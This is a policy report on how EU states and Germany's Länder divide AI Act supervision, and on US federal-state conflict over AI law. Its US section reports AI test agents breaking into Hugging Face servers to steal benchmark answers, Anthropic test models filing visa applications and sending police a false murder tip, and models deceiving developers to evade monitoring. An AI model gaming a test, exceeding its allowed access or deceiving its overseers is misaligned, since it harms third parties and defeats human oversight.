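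### Ireland shared the work among 15 bodies

Ireland designated 15 existing bodies, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission. It did this by statutory instrument, which was quick because a minister can sign such rules without a new act of parliament. In September 2025, the government declared Ireland one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the EU's AI rules (Euronews, 2025).

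Ireland named its AI authorities before giving them all the powers they would need. In 2026 the government published the outline of an AI bill to grant those powers. According to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*, the bill would let authorities open investigations on their own initiative, order companies to withdraw products, impose penalties and, under certain conditions, examine the source code of high-risk systems.

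The Irish regulators already know their sectors, but all 15 now need people who understand AI. The government plans a national AI office that would coordinate the regulators and share technical expertise with them. It was due by 2 August 2026 and would replace the enterprise minister as single point of contact.

If the Central Bank and another authority disagreed about the bank's supplier, the AI office could bring them together and propose a common reading of the Act. It could not overrule the Central Bank, so it would have to rely on persuasion. The coordinating boards that Freeman and Rossi describe are similar and have the same weakness.

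### Italy used two agencies close to the prime minister

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Both agencies already existed and have much other work, such as protecting public networks and moving public services online, so their total staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people supervise AI.

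Of the three models, Italy's has the clearest way to settle a dispute between its main AI authorities. The law created a coordinating committee in the prime minister's office, made up of the heads of the two agencies and of the government's digital department. The prime minister's office also oversees both agencies, so it can step in if they disagree. It has no such control over the Bank of Italy, which would check the loan software in the bank example.

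This closeness to the government is also the model's main weakness, because the Act requires independent supervision. The Act is stricter about AI that police, border guards and courts use, for which the market surveillance authority must be the data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions of independence. An agency under the prime minister is an awkward choice to judge whether the prime minister's government uses AI lawfully. Hungary has a similar problem, since its market surveillance authority is a government minister.

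### France and the Netherlands plan to coordinate existing regulators

France also wants existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields. The economy ministry's consumer protection directorate would coordinate them and act as the single point of contact. This was still a proposal in June 2026.

The Dutch draft law of April 2026 would give ten sector authorities, including the central bank and the financial markets authority, both market surveillance and notifying powers. The data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would share the coordinating role, with the inspectorate as the single point of contact. They have already published joint advice on how Dutch supervision should work, which suggests they can cooperate. The arrangement would combine the data protection authority's knowledge of fundamental rights with the inspectorate's knowledge of technology,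 but a company that received different answers from the two would need to know which one to follow.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in March that member states were struggling to get their regulators to cooperate across sectors and borders, and that there was no easy solution.

### Denmark legislated early but left a gap

Denmark's parliament passed its first AI supervision law on 8 May 2025, almost three months before the deadline. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* called it the first such law in the EU. The Future of Life Institute calls Italy's later law the first. The Danish law is much narrower, which may explain the disagreement.

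The bill, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), covered the supervision of practices that the AI Act prohibits. It divided them as follows:

- The Agency for Digital Government supervises bans on harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images and emotion recognition at work or school.
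- The data protection authority supervises bans on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone and on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion.
- The Court Administration supervises the courts' administrative use of AI. When courts use AI in their judicial work, they decide any questions about it themselves, and a higher court can hear an appeal.

The three authorities can enter business premises without a court order and issue temporary bans. Companies cannot appeal the authorities' decisions to another administrative body, so no ministry can settle disagreements between them. This protects the authorities' independence, but a company that received conflicting orders would have to go to court.

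Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and its transparency rules, had to wait for another law, according to a consultation note sent to the Danish parliament while it was still considering the first bill. *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* (Stage, 2025), a letter from the digital minister to a parliamentary committee, reports that the government published a draft of the second law in September 2025. It would replace the first law and cover the whole Act.

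KL, the Danish municipalities' association, complained in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) that the draft did not settle who would supervise high-risk AI in education, employment and access to public services. KL feared that several supervisors would interpret the Act differently, and wanted the Agency for Digital Government to supervise everything that municipalities do under it.

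The government planned to bring the second bill to the Folketinget in February 2026, so that the law could take effect on 2 August. It introduced the bill, but the bill lapsed because of a general election in March. The AI Act's transparency rules still began to apply on 2 August. They require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, and companies and others to label deepfakes (realistic fake or altered images, recordings or videos).

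Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet decided who would supervise these transparency rules. Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The business association Dansk Industri objected that companies could not postpone compliance in the same way and needed an authority to guide them.

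The article's summary was too broad in saying that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. Denmark had supervisors for prohibited practices, and their law was still in force. In September 2026 the Agency for Digital Government announced that it had finished its first inspections of such practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). But the Future of Life Institute's "clear" rating, which is based on whether a country has named both kinds of authority, was too generous and did not show the gap.

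The gap was also smaller in practice than it first appears. It affected, for example, a Danish shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model, but not most chatbots from model developers, because the AI Office supervises those. Denmark still has time to decide who will enforce the high-risk duties.

In August the ministry expected to reintroduce the lapsed supervision bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year that began on 6 October. That day, Computerworld's *Ny bølge af it-love på vej i Danmark* (2026) reported that the government planned a series of new IT laws, several of them for October. A separate consultation that opened in September concerned Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), a bill on how public bodies may develop and use AI with personal data.

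### Does a unitary constitution make coordination easier?

All nine states that the Future of Life Institute rated as complete in June 2026 are unitary. Of the EU's three federal states, Germany had made partial progress, and Austria and Belgium had appointed neither kind of authority. This is weak evidence that unitary states find it easier to appoint authorities, because nine countries chosen at random from the 27 would include no federal state more than a quarter of the time. The other 15 unitary states were incomplete, and four of them (Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had not appointed any authority.

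A country's past record may be a better guide. By June 2026, four of the 18 countries that received formal letters about the Data Governance Act had both kinds of AI authority, compared with five of the nine that received no letter. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that some governments are slow to appoint authorities, whatever their constitution.

In a unitary state, the central government can choose a supervisor without the regions' consent. Ireland could appoint 15 bodies with one ministerial instrument, and Italy could settle its main arrangements in one law. But ministries can still disagree about who should get the work, and an election can stop a bill, as it did in Denmark.

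After appointing the supervisors, the central government can still move a task from one regulator to another by changing the law, but it should not tell an independent regulator how to decide a case. Central banks and data protection authorities have this independence, and the AI Act requires it of market surveillance authorities as well. If two of them disagree about the bank's software, a unitary government has few options that a federal one lacks. It could ask parliament for a law that names a lead authority or sets a deadline for agreement, preferably before the high-risk duties start.

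Unitary states differ widely in how much power their regions have. In Spain and Italy, regions run most public health care, and Spain's also run schools, so regional governments will use many of the high-risk systems that national authorities supervise. Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia also have their own data protection authorities for the public sector. If a public hospital in Barcelona used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a national authority would check the system under the AI Act, but the Catalan authority would oversee how the hospital handled patients' data.

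Spain's list of fundamental rights bodies also looks more like those of the three federal states, Germany, Belgium and Austria, than like France's. Germany, Belgium and Spain each have 20 bodies on the Commission's list and Austria has 19, more than any other member state, while France has three. Governments may have used different criteria for these lists, so their length is only a rough measure.

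## How Germany, Austria and Belgium share AI oversight with their regions, 2025 to 2026

Germany's law on AI supervision took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline for naming national authorities. It made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulated telecoms, post, energy and railways, the country's main AI supervisor (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). But when a police force or school in one of the 16 German states (Länder) uses AI, an authority of that state supervises that use, and the federal government cannot tell the authority what to decide. Austria and Belgium, the EU's other federal countries, still had not named any authorities in June 2026.

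### Why Berlin cannot direct the Länder

The Länder carry out most of Germany's federal laws. Article 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes this their own responsibility, so they choose the authorities, hire the staff and pay for both. The federal government can check that they act lawfully, but it needs a special legal basis to give them instructions in individual cases. The same principle generally applies when Germany carries out an EU regulation such as the AI Act.

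The federation can create its own authority for a subject on which it may legislate, but it generally cannot share decisions with a Land authority. German lawyers call this rule the ban on mixed administration. It is meant to let citizens see which government is responsible for a decision. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the ban to job centres that the federal employment agency and local governments ran together. Both levels wanted to keep the centres, but this required a constitutional amendment, which parliament passed in 2010.

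### What the 2026 law assigns

On 28 July 2026, Germany's official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the law that divides up AI oversight, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*.

| Body | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | Supervises all AI that the law does not give to another body; single point of contact and central complaints office | Does not supervise Länder bodies' use of AI |
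| Existing product safety authorities, many of them in the Länder | AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Only products they already inspect |
| BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | AI directly connected with regulated financial business | Not a bank's other software |
| Independent chamber inside the Network Agency | High-risk AI for law enforcement, border control, courts and elections | Does not supervise Länder bodies' use of AI |
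| Authorities chosen by each Land | AI that Land and municipal bodies use, and some AI in the media | Only within that Land |
| Coordination and competence centre inside the Network Agency | Expert advice, training and common interpretations | Cannot make binding decisions |

The centre helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask. Since Parliament expanded its role in June 2026, it can also offer training and recommend ways to test AI systems on its own initiative. It can set up a committee of federal and Länder authorities. These are the powers of a coordinating board, and they depend on the other authorities' cooperation.

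Under one odd provision, the finance ministry could end up supervising its own tax administration. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax office is using AI unlawfully to administer taxes, it needs the ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry.

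### The Länder asked the federation to take over

The first dispute was over who should supervise the AI that the Länder use themselves. In September 2025 the new federal digital ministry (BMDS) published a draft law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, which would have let the Network Agency do so.

The data protection authorities of the Länder objected at once. Their joint press release, published by Datenschutz Berlin (2025), called the plan "unconstitutional", at least where a Land used AI for its own tasks. The DSK, the joint conference of the federal and Länder data protection authorities, wrote that the plan "violates the federal allocation of powers in the Basic Law". These authorities had an interest in the outcome because they wanted the work themselves. The government of Hamburg was more positive and thought the draft's structure "promises efficiency".

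Germany's federal government changed its position, and the bill it sent to parliament in early 2026 left supervision of Länder bodies to the Länder. The Bundesrat, the chamber where the Länder governments vote, then asked for federal supervision instead.

In its opinion of 27 March, the Bundesrat feared that the bill would scatter supervision among "a multitude of Land supervisory authorities", which might interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same system several times and compete for the few available specialists. It also wanted the Network Agency to take over supervision of AI in products such as toys, which Länder inspectors often check. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains the opinion and the government's reply.

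The Bundesrat's best example was tax software, much of which the Länder develop together, with one Land writing a program that all of them use. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could reach different conclusions about the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority of the Land that developed the program should assess it for all the Länder. German tax law already has a similar rule for data protection. The government promised to consider the proposal, but the final law does not include it.

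The Bundesrat also doubted the government's estimate that all the Länder and their municipalities would face a one-off cost of €28,000 and a yearly cost of €33.1 million, saying that the first figure "does not reflect reality". The government defended the estimates by saying that the Länder it had surveyed accounted for 76.5 per cent of all Länder market surveillance. But €28,000 is €1,750 per Land, which seems very little for setting up a new authority. The government also refused to pay, since under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

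The government replied that it had "considerable constitutional concerns" about a federal authority supervising Länder bodies. It rejected a 12-month delay to the Länder's new duties for the same reason, because the Network Agency would have had to carry out those duties in the meantime. The Bundesrat had also suggested letting one authority's check count for all, but the government answered that the agency "cannot make binding decisions for a responsible Land authority".

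The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, passed the law on 11 June. Two weeks later the Bundesrat's digital committee recommended sending it to mediation for a complete revision. The committee's paper, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (Bundesrat, 2026), argued that the federation could take over the work through its constitutional power to create federal authorities or through a treaty with the Länder. But on 10 July the Bundesrat decided not to request mediation (Bundesrat, 2026). A request for mediation needs an absolute majority, so abstentions count against it. Lower Saxony was among the Länder that abstained, according to its own voting record (Niedersachsen, 2026).

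For now, the law therefore leaves each Land to choose the authority that supervises its bodies. It does not include the treaty option that the Bundesrat wanted. The Bundestag (2026) resolved that Germany should keep pursuing a "one-stop shop" within its federal system. The government must evaluate the arrangement within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years.

Nobody has asked the Constitutional Court whether central supervision would be lawful. Judging by the job centre case, a treaty might not be enough if the federal and state governments shared the decisions. The Bundesrat mentioned amending the constitution, which would be the safest solution but needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

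### Why the media have their own supervisors

German broadcasting has been a matter for the Länder since 1961, when the Constitutional Court stopped the federal government from setting up its own television channel. The court also held that the state must not control broadcasting. A federal agency that could ban a newsroom's software would be hard to reconcile with both principles.

Germany's AI law makes the Länder responsible for supervising AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising when producing or distributing their services. The federal government presented this as a way to use existing media regulators, and the Bundesrat did not ask to centralise supervision. The federal international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, follows its own rules.

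If a television station failed to label an AI-generated politician in a news report, a Land authority would handle the case. If the same station used AI to choose between job applicants, the Network Agency would be responsible, because hiring is not journalism. The law does not say which Land body should supervise the media or how that body should treat public broadcasters, which normally answer to their own supervisory councils. Each Land can name a single contact for complaints and coordination, but it does not have to.

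### The data protection authorities lost most of their claim

The DSK wanted its members to supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, courts and elections, where the AI Act requires extra independence. The Länder authorities argued that they already had the skills and structures for this work.

The federal government created the independent chamber instead. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Network Agency. They decide by majority, may not take instructions from anyone, and must report to the Bundestag every year. Agency staff answer only to these members while working for the chamber.

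The Bundesrat asked the government to check whether the chamber was independent enough, and warned of an EU infringement case. The government replied that it had already done so and that the "fully independent" chamber met the requirements. Two opposition parties disagreed, according to the report of the Bundestag's digital committee, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Left objected that the same people would run the agency and the chamber, and the Greens wanted a separate independent body.

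These doubts are reasonable. The law forbids instructions to the chamber's three members, but they still run an agency that depends on the federal government for its budget and other work. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had not given the agency enough independence in energy regulation. Only that court can make the final decision on whether the chamber is independent enough.

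The data protection authorities also wanted the last word on data protection questions in AI cases. The relationship between AI supervision and data protection supervision was a main subject of the federal data protection commissioner's statement to parliament (BfDI (2026)). Under the final law, AI supervisors must involve the data protection authorities when a case affects their field, and the two sides may exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary. The law has no rule on whose view prevails. But the data protection authorities keep all their powers under the GDPR, so they can still stop unlawful use of personal data in an AI system that another authority has approved.

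### A police system, a school and a hiring tool

Suppose that in spring 2028, after the duties for high-risk AI systems have started to apply, the police in Lower Saxony buy new software that rates the reliability of evidence. A defence lawyer discovers that it rates testimony from witnesses with foreign names as less reliable.

The lawyer can complain to the Network Agency, which must forward the complaint to the authority that Lower Saxony has chosen, or to the Land's contact, and tell the lawyer where it sent the complaint. The Land authority can examine the software, and must involve the Land's data protection authority because the case concerns personal data. The coordination centre can offer technical help.

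Before acting on a breach, the Land authority must inform the body that supervises the police, normally the interior ministry, and let it comment. An authority can skip this step in an emergency with most public bodies, but not with law enforcement. The authority can then order the police to stop using the software, but it cannot fine them, because the law exempts public bodies from fines.

The law gives the Länder supervision where their own bodies sell or use AI, so the independent chamber would probably remain responsible for the private company that sold the software. It would also supervise the federal police if they used the same software. If the chamber considered the software acceptable after the Land authority had stopped its use, the coordination centre could bring the two together but not decide between them. The Bundesrat and the federal government acknowledged that such disagreements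 could cause delays that affect police work.

A state school in Lower Saxony that used AI to mark exams would also come under Land supervision. Lower Saxony could choose a different authority for schools than for the police, because the stricter independence rules for police AI do not cover education.

Oversight of the recruitment tool is simpler when a private company sells it to other private companies. The Network Agency supervises the seller and the employers, whichever Land they are based in. It can order changes to the tool or withdraw it, and for serious breaches it can impose the AI Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An employer that fails to give a rejected applicant the explanation the Act requires risks a separate German fine of up to €50,000.

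This remains true if the employer is a bank. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise more of the AI that banks use, including in management and personnel, so that each bank would deal with one authority. The government refused, because BaFin would have had to learn about subjects far from financial supervision. The government expects to settle borderline cases quickly, but the law has no special procedure for them.

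If Lower Saxony's education ministry bought the same tool to recruit teachers, the Land authority would supervise how the ministry used it. Both supervisors would apply the same EU rules, but only the private employers could be fined.

### Austria can give its Länder more instructions

Austria's constitution gives the federal government more control than Germany's does. In many fields, the governors of the nine Länder carry out federal law and must follow instructions from federal ministers. Under this system, called indirect federal administration, a minister could correct a Land that interpreted the rules differently. But outside the fields listed in the constitution, the federal government needs the Länder's consent to set up its own authorities. The two levels can also sign formal agreements under Article 15a of the constitution.

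Austria opened an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator in 2024. The desk gives information but does not enforce the AI Act.

Austria's data protection authority was preparing to supervise some AI systems. In an undated presentation, its head, Schmidl, listed the authority's problems as rising case numbers, fewer staff and complaints written with AI. It could still do its work, but "with limitations". Unlike its German counterparts, the authority also covers Länder bodies, so it could examine the evidence software wherever the police used it, though it would have difficulty finding the staff to do so.

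### Belgium needs agreements between equals

Belgium has a federal government, three regions and three language communities. Each may act only within its own field, and their laws have equal rank, so the federal parliament cannot settle a disagreement by overriding a region or community.

Belgium's communities run education, while federal law governs even local police forces. A federal authority could therefore supervise police evidence software, but it would probably need the Flemish Community's agreement to supervise exam software in a Flemish school. Belgium usually solves such problems with a cooperation agreement, based on a special law of 1980. The parliaments concerned must approve any agreement that binds citizens or creates significant costs.

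Belgium used this method for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The federal telecoms regulator became the national coordinator, and the communities' media regulators kept their own tasks. Belgium missed the February 2024 deadline, and the Commission sent it a formal letter that July.

Belgium's federal and regional elections in June 2024 made agreement harder. The federal parties took until February 2025 to form a government, and the Brussels region still had no new government at the end of 2025. An agreement that needed the region's signature would have had to wait or rely on a caretaker government with limited authority.

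### Did federalism cause the delays?

Since most unitary states were also incomplete in June 2026, federalism is clearly not necessary for a long delay.

Other EU laws show no clear pattern either. Austria named its Digital Services Act coordinator on time. In May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court for failing to appoint a coordinator or give it the necessary powers. None of the five is a federal state.

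Under Germany's previous government, the economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) had already drafted an implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the next government took office in May 2025, less than three months before the EU deadline. It created a digital ministry, which published its own draft in September, after the deadline had passed. The ministry had not yet formally consulted the Länder on the new text.

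Between September 2025 and early 2026, the German government moved supervision of Länder bodies from the Federal Network Agency to the Länder and surveyed the Länder twice about the costs, probably in part because of federalism. These steps may explain part of the wait for the bill, although the ministry also had to agree it with other federal ministries.

The Bundesrat added little time at the end, dealing with the law 29 days after the Bundestag had passed it. It could not have blocked the law permanently, because its consent was not required. Some Länder also wanted to move quickly. The government of Hesse said in response to the September draft that there was an "urgent need for action" because the deadline had passed. The federal government marked its bill as especially urgent, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. The Greens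 blamed the government for presenting the bill so late.

An election and a change of government therefore explain Germany's missed deadline better than federalism does. Denmark is a unitary state, and an election also caused a bill to fail there. The effects of elections and federalism are harder to separate in Belgium, because its federal structure means more governments must be in office and agree.

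Federalism may cause further delay after a country has named its main authorities. The Bundesrat said the Länder needed at least 12 months to choose authorities, hire staff and change their laws and budgets, but they did not get that long. Germany could therefore count as having appointed its authorities in July 2026 even if one Land had nobody ready to examine its police software.

### The case for Länder supervision

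Each Land has its own police and school laws, and its data protection authority already inspects many of the bodies that apply them. An official who knows how Lower Saxony's police collect evidence may notice a problem that the Network Agency, a telecoms regulator in Bonn, would miss. The agency may know more about AI, but the coordination centre can share that knowledge without taking over the case.

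Separate authorities also make it harder for one government to weaken supervision everywhere. If a federal government wanted looser limits on police surveillance, it might put pressure on the chamber, but it could not instruct the supervisors of the 16 Länder police forces. A Land government could still put pressure on its own supervisor, but this is harder for police AI because the Land must choose a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

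Expertise is weakest as an argument for regional oversight when a Land is small or when many Länder share the same software. Bremen has about 700,000 inhabitants and North Rhine-Westphalia about 18 million, but both need people who can examine a complicated AI system. Having all sixteen Länder check the same tax program separately would add little local knowledge.

The Länder could solve part of this problem without the federation. Their joint authority in Halle, which they created by treaty, already supervises online gambling throughout Germany. A similar body could check AI systems that several Länder use, while each Land's own authority examines how its police and schools use them. The federal government has not decided whether binding checks of this kind would be lawful for AI, and said this depends mainly on the Länder's own rules. The gambling authority is an encouraging precedent,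 but all 16 Länder had to agree to it.

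## How federal and state authorities compete over AI in the United States, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the main binding safety rules for companies that build the most advanced models come from the states. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on these "frontier" models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since 2025, President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to limit state AI laws, with little success so far.

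### When federal law displaces state law

American states can regulate AI unless the Constitution forbids it or a valid federal law displaces theirs. This displacement by federal law is called preemption. Congress can write it expressly into a statute. Courts can also find it where a company could not obey both the state and federal laws, or where federal rules leave no room for state ones.

An executive order alone does not preempt state law. The president can use one to direct federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to change anyone else's legal duties. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency that authority.

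Even Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from allowing sports betting, because the law gave orders to states rather than regulating private parties. A federal ban on state AI laws that put no federal rules in their place might face the same objection. Its defenders could cite airline deregulation, which stopped states from controlling fares and so gave airlines a right to set their own.

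Congress can override a state's AI law, but it cannot make state officials enforce a federal one. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1997, when it struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs check gun buyers' backgrounds. A federal AI law would therefore need federal enforcers or states willing to help. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, binds every member state directly, and national authorities must apply it. Germany's system is closer to the EU's, because its states (Länder) carry out most federal laws.

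### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers, according to CalMatters (2025).

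Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act closely follows California's law and applies from 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can sue a developer | Attorney General | Attorney General |
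| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also receives incident reports, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They normally do this every three months, but can set another reasonable schedule, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it.

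The public cannot request these summaries or the incident reports under California's public records law. The emergency office or the Attorney General may, but need not, pass an incident report to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary that does not identify individual companies.

SB 53 also preempts some local law by stopping Californian cities and counties from adding new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But it lets the emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

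### A hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and that the models responsible included one OpenAI had not yet released.

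OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's emergency office was the obvious place to report the hack. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

This follows from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident," which covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An alarming break-in at another company can therefore fall outside all of these categories.

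If the agents had taken personal data, California's data breach law would have separately required Hugging Face, as the victim, to tell the people affected and, if they included more than 500 Californians, the Attorney General. At first, nobody knew whether the agents had taken customer data. New York's law did not yet apply. No federal AI law required OpenAI to inform anyone in Washington, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

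The same hack in late 2026 would lead to more notifications. On 9 October, the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. They told Anthropic, which had just reported several incidents, that they also expected it to be fully transparent with the victims and the public. But they did not state a penalty for companies that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

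One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the visa incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and told the Force the next day. The company dealt with a federal department, a White House group and a city police force, none of which was the California office that collects reports on AI incidents.

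A federal bill drafted in June 2026 might have covered the Hugging Face hack. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, according to a comparison with the state laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But unlike the state laws, the bill leaves out models that use deception to evade their developer's controls.

### Congress tried to stop the states

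The first big attempt at preemption was a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, in Trump's tax and spending bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the ban included by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule requires provisions in such a bill to have a real connection to the budget, and a ban on state AI laws did not obviously have one. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants, so that states would have had to accept it to get the money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Maria Cantwell, its leading Democrat, said this held $42 billion "hostage".

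Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, but then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but the bill's negotiators left it out.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) warned that the draft could displace several state laws, including those on frontier developers.

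The two sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft, then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would have left states largely free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed House committees over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

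### The president's order and the courts

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to and withhold some broadband money from those states. He also asked two regulators to consider whether existing federal powers could displace state rules.

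The order did not suspend any state law, and the legal authority for its threat to withhold money is uncertain, because Congress normally sets the conditions for federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from San Francisco over its immigration policy without authorisation from Congress.

Courts have used an existing federal statute to displace a state AI law, which a new executive order could not do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law that required large online platforms to block or label certain election deepfakes. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 law that predates deepfakes and shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

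Other challenges have relied on constitutional rights. The AI company xAI argued that a California law on disclosing training data exposed its trade secrets and compelled it to speak, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The next month, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before a final ruling, so the lawsuit had some effect.

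Companies can also argue that a state law burdens trade in the rest of the country more than the Constitution allows. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

### Who coordinates inside the federal government

The White House's interest in preemption has since competed with a growing concern about safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Before that, the administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security.

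Since October, the Super Intelligence Force has been the main coordinating body. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

At its first official meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director will oversee an accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September, and Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems. At the meeting, the Force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts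 work with a 120-day clock*.

Trump called the September accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it. In early December they agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

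This resembles the central command that Freeman and Rossi describe. But a budget office that reviews draft regulations can hold up an agency's work, whereas the Force deals mainly with private companies. Its leaders said its demand for incident reports was "not optional", but they named no statute that made it compulsory. Companies still have good reason to comply, because the officials involved control government contracts, classified information and investigations.

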